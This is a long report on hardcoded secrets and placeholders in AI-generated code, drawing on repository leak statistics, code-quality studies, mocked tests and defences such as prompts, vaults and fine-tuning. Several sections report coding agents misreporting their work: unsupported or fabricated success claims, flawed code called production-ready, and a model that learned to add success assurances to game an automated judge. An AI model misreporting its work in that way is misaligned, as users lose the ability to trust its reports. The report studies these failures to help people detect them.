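The studies count different things. Invicti searched for one string that a program will accept as a signing secret, while Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues included labelled placeholders that would make a database connection fail. The studies also tested different models, and every model for which the table gives a count of hardcoded credentials dates from 2025 or earlier.

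Comparisons within a single study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. The same analyser found 5,199 hardcoded credentials in DeepSeek-Coder's code and 784 in people's code for the same descriptions. CodeWhisperer received the same 81 tasks as the tools that switched on debug mode.

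## How often they appear in public repositories and deployed applications

The counts in the previous section describe code as the model wrote it. Before such code reaches a public repository, a developer may have run it and replaced some placeholders with live keys. Counts from repositories mostly cover leaked live keys, not placeholders that nobody replaced.

### GitGuardian's rates for 2025

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in the 1.94 billion commits made to public GitHub repositories in 2025. By its figures, 1.5% of all commits contained a secret, compared with 3.2% of commits that named Anthropic's Claude Code as co-author.

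Commits with Claude Code's label rose from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December. Over the year, they made up 0.4% of the commits GitGuardian scanned and 0.9% of the leaks.

GitGuardian also reports the number of secrets per 1,000 commits each month. Claude Code's rate rose from almost nothing in January to a peak of 31 in August, about 2.4 times the rate for commits by people alone. By December it had fallen to 13, level with the human rate.

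| Period | Unit | Claude Code commits | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Share of commits with a secret | 3.2% | 1.5% of all public commits |
| August 2025 | Secrets per 1,000 commits | 31 | About 13 for human-only commits |
| December 2025 | Secrets per 1,000 commits | 13 | About 13 for human-only commits |

The yearly and monthly figures don't fit together. A rate of 3.2% is 32 in 1,000, which is higher than the highest month, and an average can't exceed every number that goes into it. The mismatch is also larger than it looks, because so many of the labelled commits came at the end of the year, when the rate was low. Claude Code's 0.4% share comes to about 7.76 million commits, and 2.16 million of those were in December. Even if every other month had been as bad as August, the rate for the year would be

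(5.60 × 31 + 2.16 × 13) / 7.76 ≈ 26 secrets per 1,000 commits

or 2.6%.

The difference in units makes the discrepancy worse. One commit can contain several secrets, so if 32 in every 1,000 commits had a secret, those 1,000 commits contained at least 32 secrets. The yearly percentages may also be counts of secrets, since 28.65 million divided by 1.94 billion is 1.5%, but then they should match the monthly figures, and they still don't.

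GitGuardian doesn't explain the mismatch. Perhaps the monthly chart uses a different sample or filter. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) gives both the doubled yearly rate and the later convergence without noting that they conflict.

The monthly series is more useful to someone judging a coding agent because it shows that the gap had closed by the end of the year. But it stops in December 2025, so it doesn't cover the agents people use now.

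Both sets of figures depend on what GitGuardian's detectors recognise. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes the company's count for 2024 as "a vendor measurement, not a census". That count changes with how a secret is defined, how duplicates are treated and how validity is checked, and a detected credential may never have been live. GitGuardian's filter removes some dummy credentials, so these rates are weak evidence of how common labelled placeholders are.

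### Did AI tools cause the increase?

The number of leaked secrets rose by 34% in 2025, and some accounts blame AI tools. *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), says AI coding tools "doubled the rate of secret leaks" compared with human developers. The database carries a notice that its contents aren't the OECD's official views.

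GitGuardian's numbers don't support the headline. Commits labelled as Claude Code's contained 0.9% of the leaked secrets, and at the average leak rate they would have contained 0.4%. The excess is about 0.5% of 28.65 million, or 143,000 secrets. The total grew by about 7.3 million, so Claude Code's higher rate accounts for about 2% of the growth. Other assistants and unlabelled commits would add to that, but GitGuardian gives no leak rates for them.

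Most of the growth in leaked secrets came from people writing more code. Commits grew by 43%, faster than secrets, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. AI tools probably helped people write the extra commits, so they may have contributed a great deal to the total number of leaks without making leaks more frequent in each piece of code.

Claude Code's higher rate per commit also has several possible explanations besides the quality of what it writes.

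Commit size could explain much of the difference. Longer commits have more room for keys, and from April onward Claude Code's commits were on average about twice as long as those by people alone. If that was also true in August, 2.4 times as many secrets per commit would be only about 1.2 times as many per line.

GitGuardian reports that commit lengths had evened out by the end of the year, but also that Claude Code's commits "remain consistently larger". If the lengths did even out, the fall in leaks per commit may partly reflect shorter commits.

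Commit size is partly a result of using an agent, since an agent that builds a whole feature at once produces large commits. Using one could therefore lead to more leaks even if its lines are no riskier.

New developers are another possible cause. GitGuardian reports on its website that 54% of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. As an invented example, suppose that beginners leak 30 secrets per 1,000 commits and experienced developers leak 10, with or without AI. If beginners make 80% of Claude Code's commits and 20% of the others, Claude Code's rate will be 26 and the other rate 14. Claude Code would appear to nearly double the leak rate even though it had no effect. GitGuardian doesn't split its results by experience, so they can't be used to tell how strong this effect was.

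People who use AI tools may also build programs that need more keys. A chatbot needs a key for a model provider and often others for a search service and a database, while a commit that fixes a typo needs none. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked keys for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. That increase accounts for about 8% of the growth in all leaked secrets. A fair test would compare commits that connect to the same service, written with and without an assistant.

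The co-author label is optional, and people who keep it may differ from people who remove it. AI-assisted commits without the label are also counted as human, which makes the measured gap too small if assistants do raise the leak rate. This miscounting doesn't explain why the gap closed, because the human rate was about 13 in both August and December while Claude Code's fell.

### Comparing code from the same repository

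GitGuardian's 2025 report found at least one leaked secret in 6.4% of repositories where developers used GitHub Copilot, compared with 4.6% of all public repositories. The rate was about 40% higher, but this doesn't show that Copilot wrote any of the secrets. More active repositories have more chances to leak a secret and may also be more likely to have a Copilot user.

Comparing code within one repository removes some of these differences. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this using files with comments that credit an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT". They searched GitHub for mentions of 11 tools up to the end of 2025 and found 44,616 files. Many of these only mentioned a tool, for example because the program sends requests to it. Filtering with rules, a language model and some manual checks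 left 19,816 files from 12,749 commits.

A comment may apply to one function or to a whole file, so Mao and colleagues worked out which code each comment referred to. They checked some of the results by hand and judged 98 of 100 files and 87 of 100 single functions to be correctly labelled.

They then looked for up to two pieces of human code to compare with each AI sample. The human code had to meet these conditions:

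- It came from the same repository and was in the same programming language.
- It dated from before the first known AI-assisted commit in that repository.
- The project had already reached at least 80% of its final size and was no longer growing or shrinking quickly.
- Its length was within 20% of the AI sample's, where such a match existed, and it came from the nearest possible folder.

Mao and colleagues found fewer hardcoded sensitive values, such as passwords and API keys, in the AI files than in the matched human files, but they present the rates only in a chart. Improta and colleagues found the opposite for single Java functions, where all three models hardcoded credentials more often than people did.

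The matching is a strength, but it makes the human code older than the AI code, and habits and safeguards may have changed in between. GitHub, for example, now blocks many uploads that contain a recognisable key, and some of the human code may predate that protection. An established project may also have its database password in an old file, so a new file can use the existing connection without a password of its own. Either would make the AI file look cleaner for reasons unrelated to the model.

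The files treated as human-written may include some unlabelled AI code, although choosing early commits reduces that risk. Developers who credit ChatGPT in a comment may be unusually careful, or they may be students who have to declare AI use. A search for suspicious strings doesn't show whether a password is live, a working default or a labelled placeholder.

*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) used a similar search in February 2024, before coding agents were common. It collected 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, over 90% of them credited to ChatGPT. Removing files that mentioned a tool outside a comment left 7,117. The analyser CodeQL found a known type of weakness in 861 of these (12.1%).

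Hardcoded passwords and hardcoded credentials were two of the five most severe weakness types that Schreiber and Tippe found, with severity scores of 8.64 and 8.57 out of 10. These scores are averages over publicly recorded vulnerabilities of each type in all kinds of software, so they don't measure how dangerous the passwords in these files were.

Schreiber and Tippe don't give the number of hardcoded credentials, but it can't have been very high, because neither type is among the five most common for any combination of tool and language. In ChatGPT's JavaScript, the fifth most common type had 59 of the 1,371 findings, so neither type of hardcoded credential could have had more than 59.

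Some of those findings may be in code the model didn't write. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the attribution comment as AI-generated, but the first security-relevant finding was typically 43 lines below it. They also had no human-written code for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT made such weaknesses more common.

### Why the results can all be true

Suppose a developer asks a chatbot for a function that sends email. The chatbot follows good practice and writes one that reads the password from a .env file. The developer puts the real password in that file and accidentally uploads it with the rest of the project. A study of source code would find no hardcoded credential in the function, but GitGuardian would count a leaked secret, and would attribute it to Claude Code if the commit carried Claude Code's label.

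Schreiber and Tippe removed 5,134 JSON files and 629 YAML files from their collection because they wanted code that runs. People often keep settings in these formats, so the collection leaves out many configuration files. GitGuardian's count includes configuration files.

The studies also cover different ways of working. Mao and colleagues found that AI-assisted commits were smaller and more localised than human ones, while GitGuardian found that Claude Code's commits were about twice as long as human ones for most of 2025. Most of the attribution comments name general chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer who pastes one function from a chat window into an existing project makes a small change, whereas a coding agent that creates a new application also writes its configuration and is more likely to work with real keys.

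Improta and colleagues studied functions that no developer had reviewed. A developer may remove a hardcoded password before keeping a generated function, or may reject the function. So even if models hardcode credentials more often than people do, the generated code that developers keep could contain fewer of them than code written by people.

### Who causes the leak

A live key for an outside service has to come from the user or from files on the user's computer, except in rare cases where a model reproduces a memorised key. Users had pasted in most of the real keys in the ChatGPT conversations described earlier. A model can, however, generate a database password or signing secret that works. Of the secrets GitGuardian found in 2025, 55.4% had the format of a specific service, and the rest were generic.

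An agent may publish a key that the user supplied. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes such a case. The researchers planted fake credentials among the files of a machine-learning project on healthcare, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish the project and upload the code to GitLab.

At step 36, the agent displayed the .env file, noticed what it called AWS credentials and dismissed them as "not relevant". At step 391, it uploaded a file containing a key for a machine-learning experiment tracking service. It got full marks for the visible task but failed the hidden safety check. No person chose to upload the leaked key, though a single run doesn't show how often agents do this.

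GitGuardian argues that leaked secrets "ultimately reflect human decisions", since developers control what goes into a commit and can ignore a warning or tell the assistant to include a key. In a later article, it adds that the gap between 3.2% and 1.5% isn't simply a failure of the tool. A developer interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said that vulnerabilities "come from people, not from the tools".

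This control can be weak in practice. Another developer in the same study looks for hardcoded API keys when he reviews code, but finds them easy to miss when reading AI output quickly. If an assistant produces more code than its user can read carefully, the user still makes the final decision but knows less about what is in the commit.

The opposing view is that tools set the default and most people accept it. In *Secret protection must scale with software*, a post on GitHub's blog, Havens (2026) argues that tools that help developers create more software should also do more of the work of protecting it.

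Many AI applications use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Popular MCP setup guides use a placeholder such as `--figma-api-key=YOUR-KEY` to show where a key goes in a configuration file, which people often upload with their code. Users who follow the instructions replace the placeholder with a live key. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked when it tested them.

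The placeholder in such a guide is harmless, but developers will put the live key where the placeholder was. The same applies to generated code. If a model writes `api_key = "YOUR_API_KEY"` in a source file, the easiest way to make the program work is to put the real key in that line, whereas code that reads an environment variable makes it easiest to keep the key out of the source file.

GitGuardian also suggests that improvements in either the model or the software around it contributed to the fall in Claude Code's rate, noting that the decline coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025. If a better model leads to fewer leaks, the earlier model was part of the cause of the higher rate. The timing is weak evidence, though, because the rate peaked in July and August, before the release, and the people using Claude Code were also changing as its monthly commits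 grew into the millions.

Controlled experiments would separate the tool's effect from the user's. Schreiber and Tippe mention two such experiments on security in general, with opposite results. In one, people who used OpenAI's Codex introduced more vulnerabilities than a control group and were more confident in their code. In the other, people with an AI assistant did better on security.

The earlier comparisons of GPT-4o in two parts of one code editor, and of CodeWhisperer with six other tools, are more relevant because the requests were the same each time, so the differences probably came from the tools. A careful developer can correct a bad default, but a tool's maker can change it for every user at once, including those who don't know to check.

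### Keys that still work

Unlike the repository counts above, Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) counts only live credentials. The company searched The Stack v3, a 2025 copy of 224 million public repositories made for training language models, and tested each credential it found with the service that had issued it. In July 2026, 543,699 different credentials still worked.

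Truffle Security found about 2.4 live credentials for every 1,000 repositories. GitGuardian reports that 56 of every 1,000 public repositories it monitored in 2025 exposed at least one secret. Part of the difference is that Truffle Security searched only the current main version of each repository, which leaves out keys deleted since earlier commits. It also counted only credentials that an issuer accepted almost a year after the repositories were copied, so its total leaves out working defaults such as `supersecretkey`.

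The scan doesn't separate AI-assisted code from other code, and much of what it found is too old to have come from coding agents. Half of the live credentials had been public for at least 784 days, so they were exposed by early June 2024, before Claude Code existed, and the oldest dates from 2009.

GitHub's push protection blocks uploads containing keys in a known format. Truffle Security estimates that it roughly halves the rate at which recognisable credentials reach public code. Developers still published just under 200,000 of the working credentials after GitHub had switched it on by default. Of all the working credentials, 51.8% had a format that push protection doesn't recognise.

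### Applications in use

Public repositories are a poor sample of the software companies run. Many contain exercises or abandoned experiments, and companies usually keep their own application code private. GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, nearly six times the share for public ones. GitGuardian suggests that developers are less careful when they think outsiders can't see the code.

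GitGuardian also searched systems that organisations had left open to the internet by mistake. Some were GitLab servers, which store source code. Others were registries of Docker images, which are packages containing a program and everything it needs to run. A server can start a program directly from its image, so an image is closer to the deployed application than a repository is.

| | GitLab servers | Docker registries |
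|---|---|---|
| Secrets found | 57,000 | 23,000 |
| Share of all secrets that worked | 12% | 15% |
| Share of cloud credentials that worked | 47% | 60% |
| Share of data-storage credentials that worked | 4% | 32% |

The largest difference in these rows is for data storage, which includes databases. One likely reason is that source code contains many database passwords for tests, old systems or a developer's own computer, while an image more often contains the password that the running program uses. These figures cover code from all sources. A password that failed the test may still work from inside the company's network.

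A web application can expose keys even when its repository and images are private, because any visitor can read the part of the application that the browser downloads. A live secret key in that part is available to everyone, as in the earlier study of credentials in one organisation's websites. A count of every key-like string would mix such leaks with labelled placeholders and with keys meant to be in the browser, such as Stripe's publishable keys.

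Signing secrets such as `supersecretkey` usually stay on the server, so a scanner that only reads the code a website sends to the browser will miss them. Finding them requires an active test like the one in Invicti's scanner. These secrets could be less common on live websites than in the applications that Invicti generated, if owners replace them before launch.

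## Checking whether code that looks finished works

A generated program can start without errors, pass its tests and display every page correctly even though its main feature doesn't work. A labelled placeholder normally causes an error when the program first uses it, but other code can hide that error.

### A receipt without a payment

Suppose the model that wrote the example shop also wrote its checkout and a test for the checkout, but the payment key in the `.env` file is still `YOUR_API_KEY`.

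```
# checkout.py
API_KEY = os.environ["PAYMENT_API_KEY"]

def charge(client, card, amount):
    try:
        return client.pay(key=API_KEY, card=card, amount=amount)
    except Exception:
        return {"status": "paid", "receipt": "R-1001"}

# test_checkout.py
def test_charge():
    client = Mock()
    client.pay.return_value = {"status": "paid", "receipt": "R-1"}
    assert charge(client, "test card", 2500)["status"] == "paid"
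```

The code compiles and the test passes. When a real customer clicks "Pay", this happens:

1. The function `charge` sends the card details and the key `YOUR_API_KEY` to the payment company.
2. The payment company has no record of that key and refuses the request.
3. The payment library raises an exception, an error signal that interrupts the program unless some code handles it.
4. The `except` block handles every kind of exception, so the function returns sample data with the status "paid".
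5. The shop marks the order as paid and displays receipt R-1001.

No money has moved. The owner may notice only when the payments don't arrive, or when two customers turn out to have the same receipt number.

Each part of this code is there for a sensible reason. The model wrote a placeholder because it had no payment key, the mock prevents tests from charging real cards, and the `except` block lets the shop respond when the payment company is unavailable. But the mock also keeps the test from contacting the payment company, and the `except` block suppresses the error that would have exposed the placeholder at the first sale.

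The test passes whether the payment call succeeds or fails, because the mock and the `except` block both return "paid". A better test could have the mock reject the key and require `charge` to return something other than "paid", and the current code would fail it.

### A login that works with a public secret

The login, by contrast, does everything the owner asked for even if the signing secret is `supersecretkey`. A test can log in as a customer, check that the administrator's pages stay closed, and pass without any mock. A test would reveal the weakness only if it forged an administrator's token, as Invicti's researcher did.

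In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for generated code that works but isn't secure. They gave 150 security-related Python tasks to seven agent systems, all running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and got 1,030 usable results. Of these, 252 passed the syntax and functional checks but were flagged by a static analyser or by a score for how easily an attacker could exploit the code. The researchers read all 252 and confirmed flaws in 170.

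Ten of the 170 results were hardcoded secrets, such as signing keys and passwords. The login code around them was often correct, so somebody who only checks that logging in works could easily miss them. Four other results kept an unsafe setting, such as debug mode or a default login, from the code the agent had received.

Ten in 1,030 is about 1%, but this isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary programming. Many of the tasks concerned other weaknesses, such as unsafe file paths, and the researchers chose later tasks to find more examples of rare flaws.

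Four of the systems divided the work among several roles, usually including a reviewer. In the confirmed cases, the reviewer rarely noticed the flaw. The same small model played every role, so these results don't show how well a stronger model would review the code.

### A fallback that hides the missing value

Generated code often reads a secret from an environment variable but supplies another value in case the variable doesn't exist:

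```
SECRET = os.getenv("JWT_SECRET", "supersecretkey")
```

The second value is a hardcoded fallback that Python uses when nobody has set `JWT_SECRET`, though at a glance this looks like the recommended practice of keeping secrets out of the code.

Suppose the owner generates a random signing secret on a laptop, stores it in the .env file and correctly keeps that file out of the repository. When a hosting company installs the shop from the repository, the .env file is missing, so the public version of the shop signs its tokens with `supersecretkey`. Tests on the laptop couldn't have revealed this, because the shop used the random secret there. A misspelled variable name on the server would have the same effect.

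The checkout reads its key with `os.environ["PAYMENT_API_KEY"]`, which has no fallback. If that variable were missing on the server, the program would stop with an error that names it.

A fallback value is harmless for a setting such as the number of products per page, where any reasonable value works, but not for a secret. A random-looking fallback, like the one in the web service that an agent wrote for Irregular, only makes the problem harder to spot.

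The checkout's `except` block does the same with a result instead of a setting, substituting one that looks right when the real one is missing.

### What tests with mocks leave out

Mocks are most common in the parts of a program that depend on something outside it. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that in 83% of tests with mocks, developers used them because the real component was hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable. A payment service, for example, is unavailable to a program that has no key for it.

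Their own example is a payment function that may contact a bank up to three times if the connection times out. In the test, a mock bank times out once and then approves the payment. A faulty version contacts the bank again after the approval. It still returns "true", as the correct version does, so a test that checks only the result passes for both. A test that also counts the requests catches the fault, which could make a real bank authorise the same purchase twice.

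Ning and colleagues measured how well models write mocks. They collected test suites for 165 pieces of real Java and Python code, then removed the mocks, their return values, and the checks on how the program uses the mocks. Six models and three coding agents had to fill the gaps. The three agents all ran DeepSeek-v4-pro and had no access to the code of the components that the mocks replaced.

Almost all the tests that the agents delivered passed, partly because the researchers saved an agent's intermediate work only once all its tests passed. The F1 score in the table is more interesting because it shows how closely the tests matched the reference versions. It combines the share of generated items that also appear in the reference with the share of the reference that the model reproduced.

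| Python tasks, average F1 | Three agents | Six models without an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which components to replace | 82% | 84% |
| What the mocks return | 49% | 68% |
| Checks on how the program uses them | 45% | 72% |

On the Java tasks, the agents did at least as well as the models on all three. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, since a mock can return a different but equally realistic answer. But Ning and colleagues examined 660 failures by hand and found ten types of error, some of which can go unnoticed when tests pass.

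Agents also seem to use mocks more than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) analysed 1,254,878 commits from 2025 in 2,168 repositories that contained files for a coding agent. The study identified agents by author and co-author labels, and mocks by names containing words such as "mock" or "fake".

| Share of test-changing commits that add mocks | Agents | Others |
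|---|---|---|
| All repositories together | 36% | 26% |
| Typical repository with 10 to 49 agent commits | 27% | 24% |
| Typical repository with 50 or more agent commits | 36% | 28% |

The 36% is a share of only those agents' commits that change test files, though the abstract describes it simply as a share of agents' commits. Of all the agents' commits, 8.1% added mocks to tests, compared with 3.4% of other commits.

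The difference between agents and people is smaller within the same repository. Hora and Robbes rate it as negligible in repositories where agents made fewer than 50 commits and small where they made more. The count also doesn't show whether a mock replaced a service that needs a credential, or whether another test contacts the real service. It is a reason to check what the mocks replace, but it isn't evidence that the tests are bad.

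### Functions that only look complete

Sometimes the placeholder is program logic instead of a key. In *When the Code Autopilot Breaks*, Morabito and Wu (2025) had GPT-4o and several open models prepare a machine-learning model for a small Arduino circuit board and write the program to run it. A program counted as successful only if it compiled, ran without errors and did its job on the device. The success rates were 15%, 25% and 30% for three layouts of the same prompt.

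Some of the failed programs compiled. One included the right libraries but read a colour sensor and never ran the machine-learning model. A script for converting the model contained an empty function with the comment "Replace this with actual data generation logic". The function is a placeholder, like `YOUR_API_KEY`, but the comment at least shows that code is missing.

Other scripts processed a dataset and printed a success message but never saved the output. Some also printed the location of a file that didn't exist, and the error appeared only when the next program tried to open it. Morabito and Wu recommend checking that the file exists instead of trusting the message. For the checkout, this would mean looking for the payment in the payment company's records.

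These models are now old, so the examples illustrate the problem but don't show how often current models cause it.

More recent evidence comes from complaints by users. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 issues that people had filed on GitHub about 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these down to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as real safety failures. One failure could belong to several categories:

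- In 86 cases, the agent claimed without evidence to have done or investigated something.
- In 53 cases, it produced false evidence, such as invented logs or data fields.
- In 50 cases, it presented flawed or untested work with great confidence. One agent called its code production-ready although it contained 16 serious SQL injection flaws.

The 53 cases are the closest available count of made-up results like the checkout's receipt, but they also include other inventions, such as a false history of code changes. Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed 185 earlier papers, and none covered any of these three categories. Complaints can't give a failure rate, because people report only the failures they notice, and a convincing fake receipt is hard to spot.

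### What agents report about their work

An owner who doesn't read code may know about the work only from the agent's final message. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared such messages with records of what the agents had done. Both came from the real sessions of developers on public projects who had agreed to share their logs.

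They first collected claims that the agent had corrected, or admitted were wrong or unsupported, after a user challenged them. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. The sample included only these faulty claims, so the percentage doesn't measure how often agents overstate their success.

To estimate an overall rate, Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports from a separate random sample of sessions. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%). Some claims were minor, such as a wrong number of files, and others concerned whether the work was finished.

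In 56 of the 339 classified claims, the agent treated a partial result as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent had rebuilt a plug-in that hung on startup. It tested the plug-in in isolation with a mock, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plug-in should start normally, but it hung again when the user tried it in the actual program. The agent should have reported that the plug-in had started with a mock and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program.

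Correcting such claims typically took three more messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. The checkout case would be worse, because the user would not see a failure to challenge.

### Five checks, in order

The owner can find both the missing payment and the weak login before launch. It makes sense to start by listing every outside value that the program needs, including keys, passwords, signing secrets, and the addresses of other services. A text search finds most of them:

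```
grep -rniE "getenv|environ|secret|password|api_key|https?://" .
```

For each value, the list should include any fallback and who checks the value. In the shop, this search finds the fallback for `JWT_SECRET` and the administrator's password in `seed.py`. It can miss values with unusual names, which is one reason to continue checking.

Next, the owner starts the program with none of the values set, using a clean machine because programs can pick up credentials that other tools have saved on a developer's own computer. The program should fail to start and report which values are missing, as it does for `PAYMENT_API_KEY`. The owner then supplies the values one at a time. If the program starts while `JWT_SECRET` is still unset, the code must either contain a fallback or read that variable only later.

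The third check is to call a real test service. With a test key from the owner's own account, a purchase in the shop should create a test payment in the payment company's records. The receipt doesn't prove that this happened, because the shop produces it. The owner should then try again with a deliberately wrong key. If the shop still displays a receipt, something like the `except` block is producing a false result.

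No outside service can check a signing secret, so the owner can instead sign an administrator's token with the fallback value from the list and send it to the shop. If the shop accepts the token, strangers can get in the same way.

After that, the tests should use the test service instead of mocks. The checkout's test will still pass with the wrong key, because the `except` block returns "paid" when the payment company refuses the request. The test has to look up the payment at the payment company, where the shop's code can't create a false record. Some mocks are worth keeping to test conditions such as timeouts, which a real service won't produce on request, but each outside service needs at least one test that contacts it.

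Finally, the owner compares the agent's report with the change. By this point, the owner knows what the report should mention, such as the missing payment key. Yang and colleagues suggest asking, for any claim of success, which conditions the agent tested and whether the evidence comes from the right version. In one of their cases, an agent reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an older version that was still running.

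A language model can help with the comparison. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the session records and asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it found 60% of those they had identified, and 79% of its flags were correct. A version of the check that used the error types from their earlier cases found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct.

### Two readings of a placeholder

One view is that a labelled placeholder is the right output. The model has no payment key, and an invented one would be worse because it would look real. `YOUR_API_KEY` shows the owner what to supply, and if the owner forgets, the program fails visibly unless other code hides the error.

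The other view is that the model reproduces the form of finished code without tracking whether it works. Finished programs have a key, a test, an error handler and a success message, so the model writes all four. This would explain the receipt for a failed payment and the success message for a file a script never saved. It also fits Bai and colleagues' suggestion that hardcoded secrets come from a tendency to write examples that run instead of code that is safe to put online.

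Both views can be true of the same program. In the checkout, the key fits the first view and the `except` block fits the second. Labels help distinguish the two cases, since `YOUR_API_KEY` is visibly unfinished and nothing marks R-1001 as sample data. But a label is weak evidence on its own, because a model can copy `your-secret-key-change-it-in-production` from its training data like any other string.

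Lack of access also excuses only some placeholders. A payment key has to come from the owner, but an agent can generate a signing secret with one command, so a placeholder for that secret, even a labelled one, is work the agent could have finished.

The agent's report is better evidence than the label of whether the agent is keeping track of the missing key. An agent that is should list the key among the remaining work, while one that only imitates finished work may write that the checkout is complete. The 435 sampled reports don't support one view over the other for agents in general, since 37% contained an unfaithful claim and the researchers found none in the rest. A more direct test would be to give an agent the same task twice, once with a working test key and once without. If both reports describe a finished checkout, the agent's report doesn't depend on whether payments work.

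The agent's behavior when told to deploy the shop is even more informative. It could generate the signing secret, ask for the payment key and refuse to open the checkout until it has one. Or it could put the shop online with the placeholders and report success. Invicti's prompts for production-ready applications come close to this test, and the models still wrote labelled signing secrets. But those models only had to write code, and a model may behave differently when it also has to put the program online.

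None of these observations would show that a model meant to deceive anyone. Al Hasan and Biswas call an unsupported claim of having done something "deception", and use "fabrication" when the agent also produces false evidence, but they state that both words describe the output, not the model's intent. Training could produce such output without any intent if it rewards reports that sound successful. Yang and colleagues give the example of Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from an automated judge without making its predictions more accurate.

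An agent's later admission doesn't prove intent either. In the cases Yang and colleagues collected, the agent admitted the problem only after a user challenged the claim. This shows that the model could recognise the mistake once someone pointed it out, but not that it had recognised it when it wrote the report.

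## Keeping the values out: instructions, training, scanning and start-up checks

The easiest way to keep stand-in values out of a program is to state in the request where each value should come from. Small changes in wording can matter, since the word "secure" was sometimes enough to make an agent generate a database password properly. The second half of the study by Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues suggests that general requests for security do much less to prevent hardcoded credentials.

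### Asking for safer code

The researchers had already collected the code that five models wrote for ten unfinished web programs. They then tried three kinds of prompt on the same tasks:

- **Negative example:** the prompt contained an insecure version of the code and told the model not to write anything like it.
- **Security rules:** the prompt listed general rules, such as validating all input and not making private information visible.
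- **Meta prompting:** the model first wrote its own instructions for secure programming, which the researchers added to each task.

They also tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. The table averages their results over models and languages. GPT-5 is missing from the fine-tuning row because OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning for it.

| Method | Reduction in programs with any weakness | Tasks where it introduced a new kind of weakness | Reduction in hardcoded credentials |
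|---|---|---|---|
| Negative example | 12% | 20% | Less than half |
| Security rules | 36% | 23% | Half at most |
| Meta prompting | 46% | 20% | No figure given |
| Fine-tuning | 65% | 11% | No figure given |

The first two prompts eliminated SQL injection from the code of every model except GPT-5 but had only a weak effect on credentials, possibly because neither prompt specified what was wrong. The printed negative example labels the code insecure without pointing to a line, and the printed list of rules doesn't mention where a password should come from. The model has to infer that `passwd="yourpassword"` in a database connection is the problem.

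Some of the new weaknesses came from attempts to follow the instructions. Models that tried to validate input wrote regular expressions so inefficient that a visitor could tie up the server with carefully chosen text. On the JavaScript task about hardcoded credentials, Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse with meta prompting than without it, though the extra weaknesses may have been of other kinds.

More specific instructions seem to work better for credentials. Scanners found no hardcoded secrets in Ong and Vikati's sessions, where the prompts specified how the program should get its signing secret. But specific instructions don't always help. When Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues named the secure functions to use in three tasks, the total severity of the weaknesses fell by 70–73% in Python, but in Java the change ranged from a 37% fall to a 12% rise. The example prompt in their paper concerns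 file paths, so these results are only indirect evidence about passwords.

Many coding agents read standing instructions from a file in the project, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code. For the shop, the file could contain these lines:

```
Read every key, password and signing secret from an environment variable.
Do not give any of them a fallback value. If one is missing, exit and name it.
Never make up a secret. Generate it with Python's secrets module.
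At the end, list every value that I still have to supply.
```

This costs a few minutes, but an agent can still ignore it.

The owner can also keep live keys away from the agent. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes a vault that holds the keys, so the agent only names the service it needs to contact. Software outside the agent's reach then adds the key to the request, but only if the request is going to that service's address. Because the agent never receives the key, it can't copy it into a file the way the agent in the OSWorld 2.0 example did.

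Corvic AI, which makes this vault, ran 16 checks on it, and none of them exposed a key. One connection failed because the vault sent the key in the wrong part of the request. A vault doesn't limit what the agent can do with a connection it is allowed to use, or stop the agent from making up a signing secret.

### Training the model

Fine-tuning worked best overall, but it is mainly an option for companies that make models or coding tools. The researchers wrote 54 secure examples per programming language and trained each model separately for each language.

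The safer code didn't always work as well. The researchers had GPT-6 Sol write tests for the programs, then ran the tests on the code from before and after fine-tuning. In Go, fine-tuning reduced the number of programs with a weakness by 87%, but the four models' average pass rate fell from 86% to 71%. In Java, the pass rate rose from 90% to 94%. If the researchers had only counted weaknesses, they would have missed any program that lost its weakness because it stopped working.

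The training examples covered the same ten tasks as the test, so the models may partly have learned those tasks rather than how to write secure code. Much of the improvement remained on three new tasks, though none of them was about hardcoded credentials. With GPT-4.1 in Python, severity fell by 83% on the new tasks and 74% on the original ones. With DeepSeek R1 in Java, it fell by 61% on the new tasks and 79% on the original ones.

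Model makers have far more data and computing power than these researchers, and a better model may explain part of the fall in Claude Code's leak rate in late 2025.

### Changing the published example

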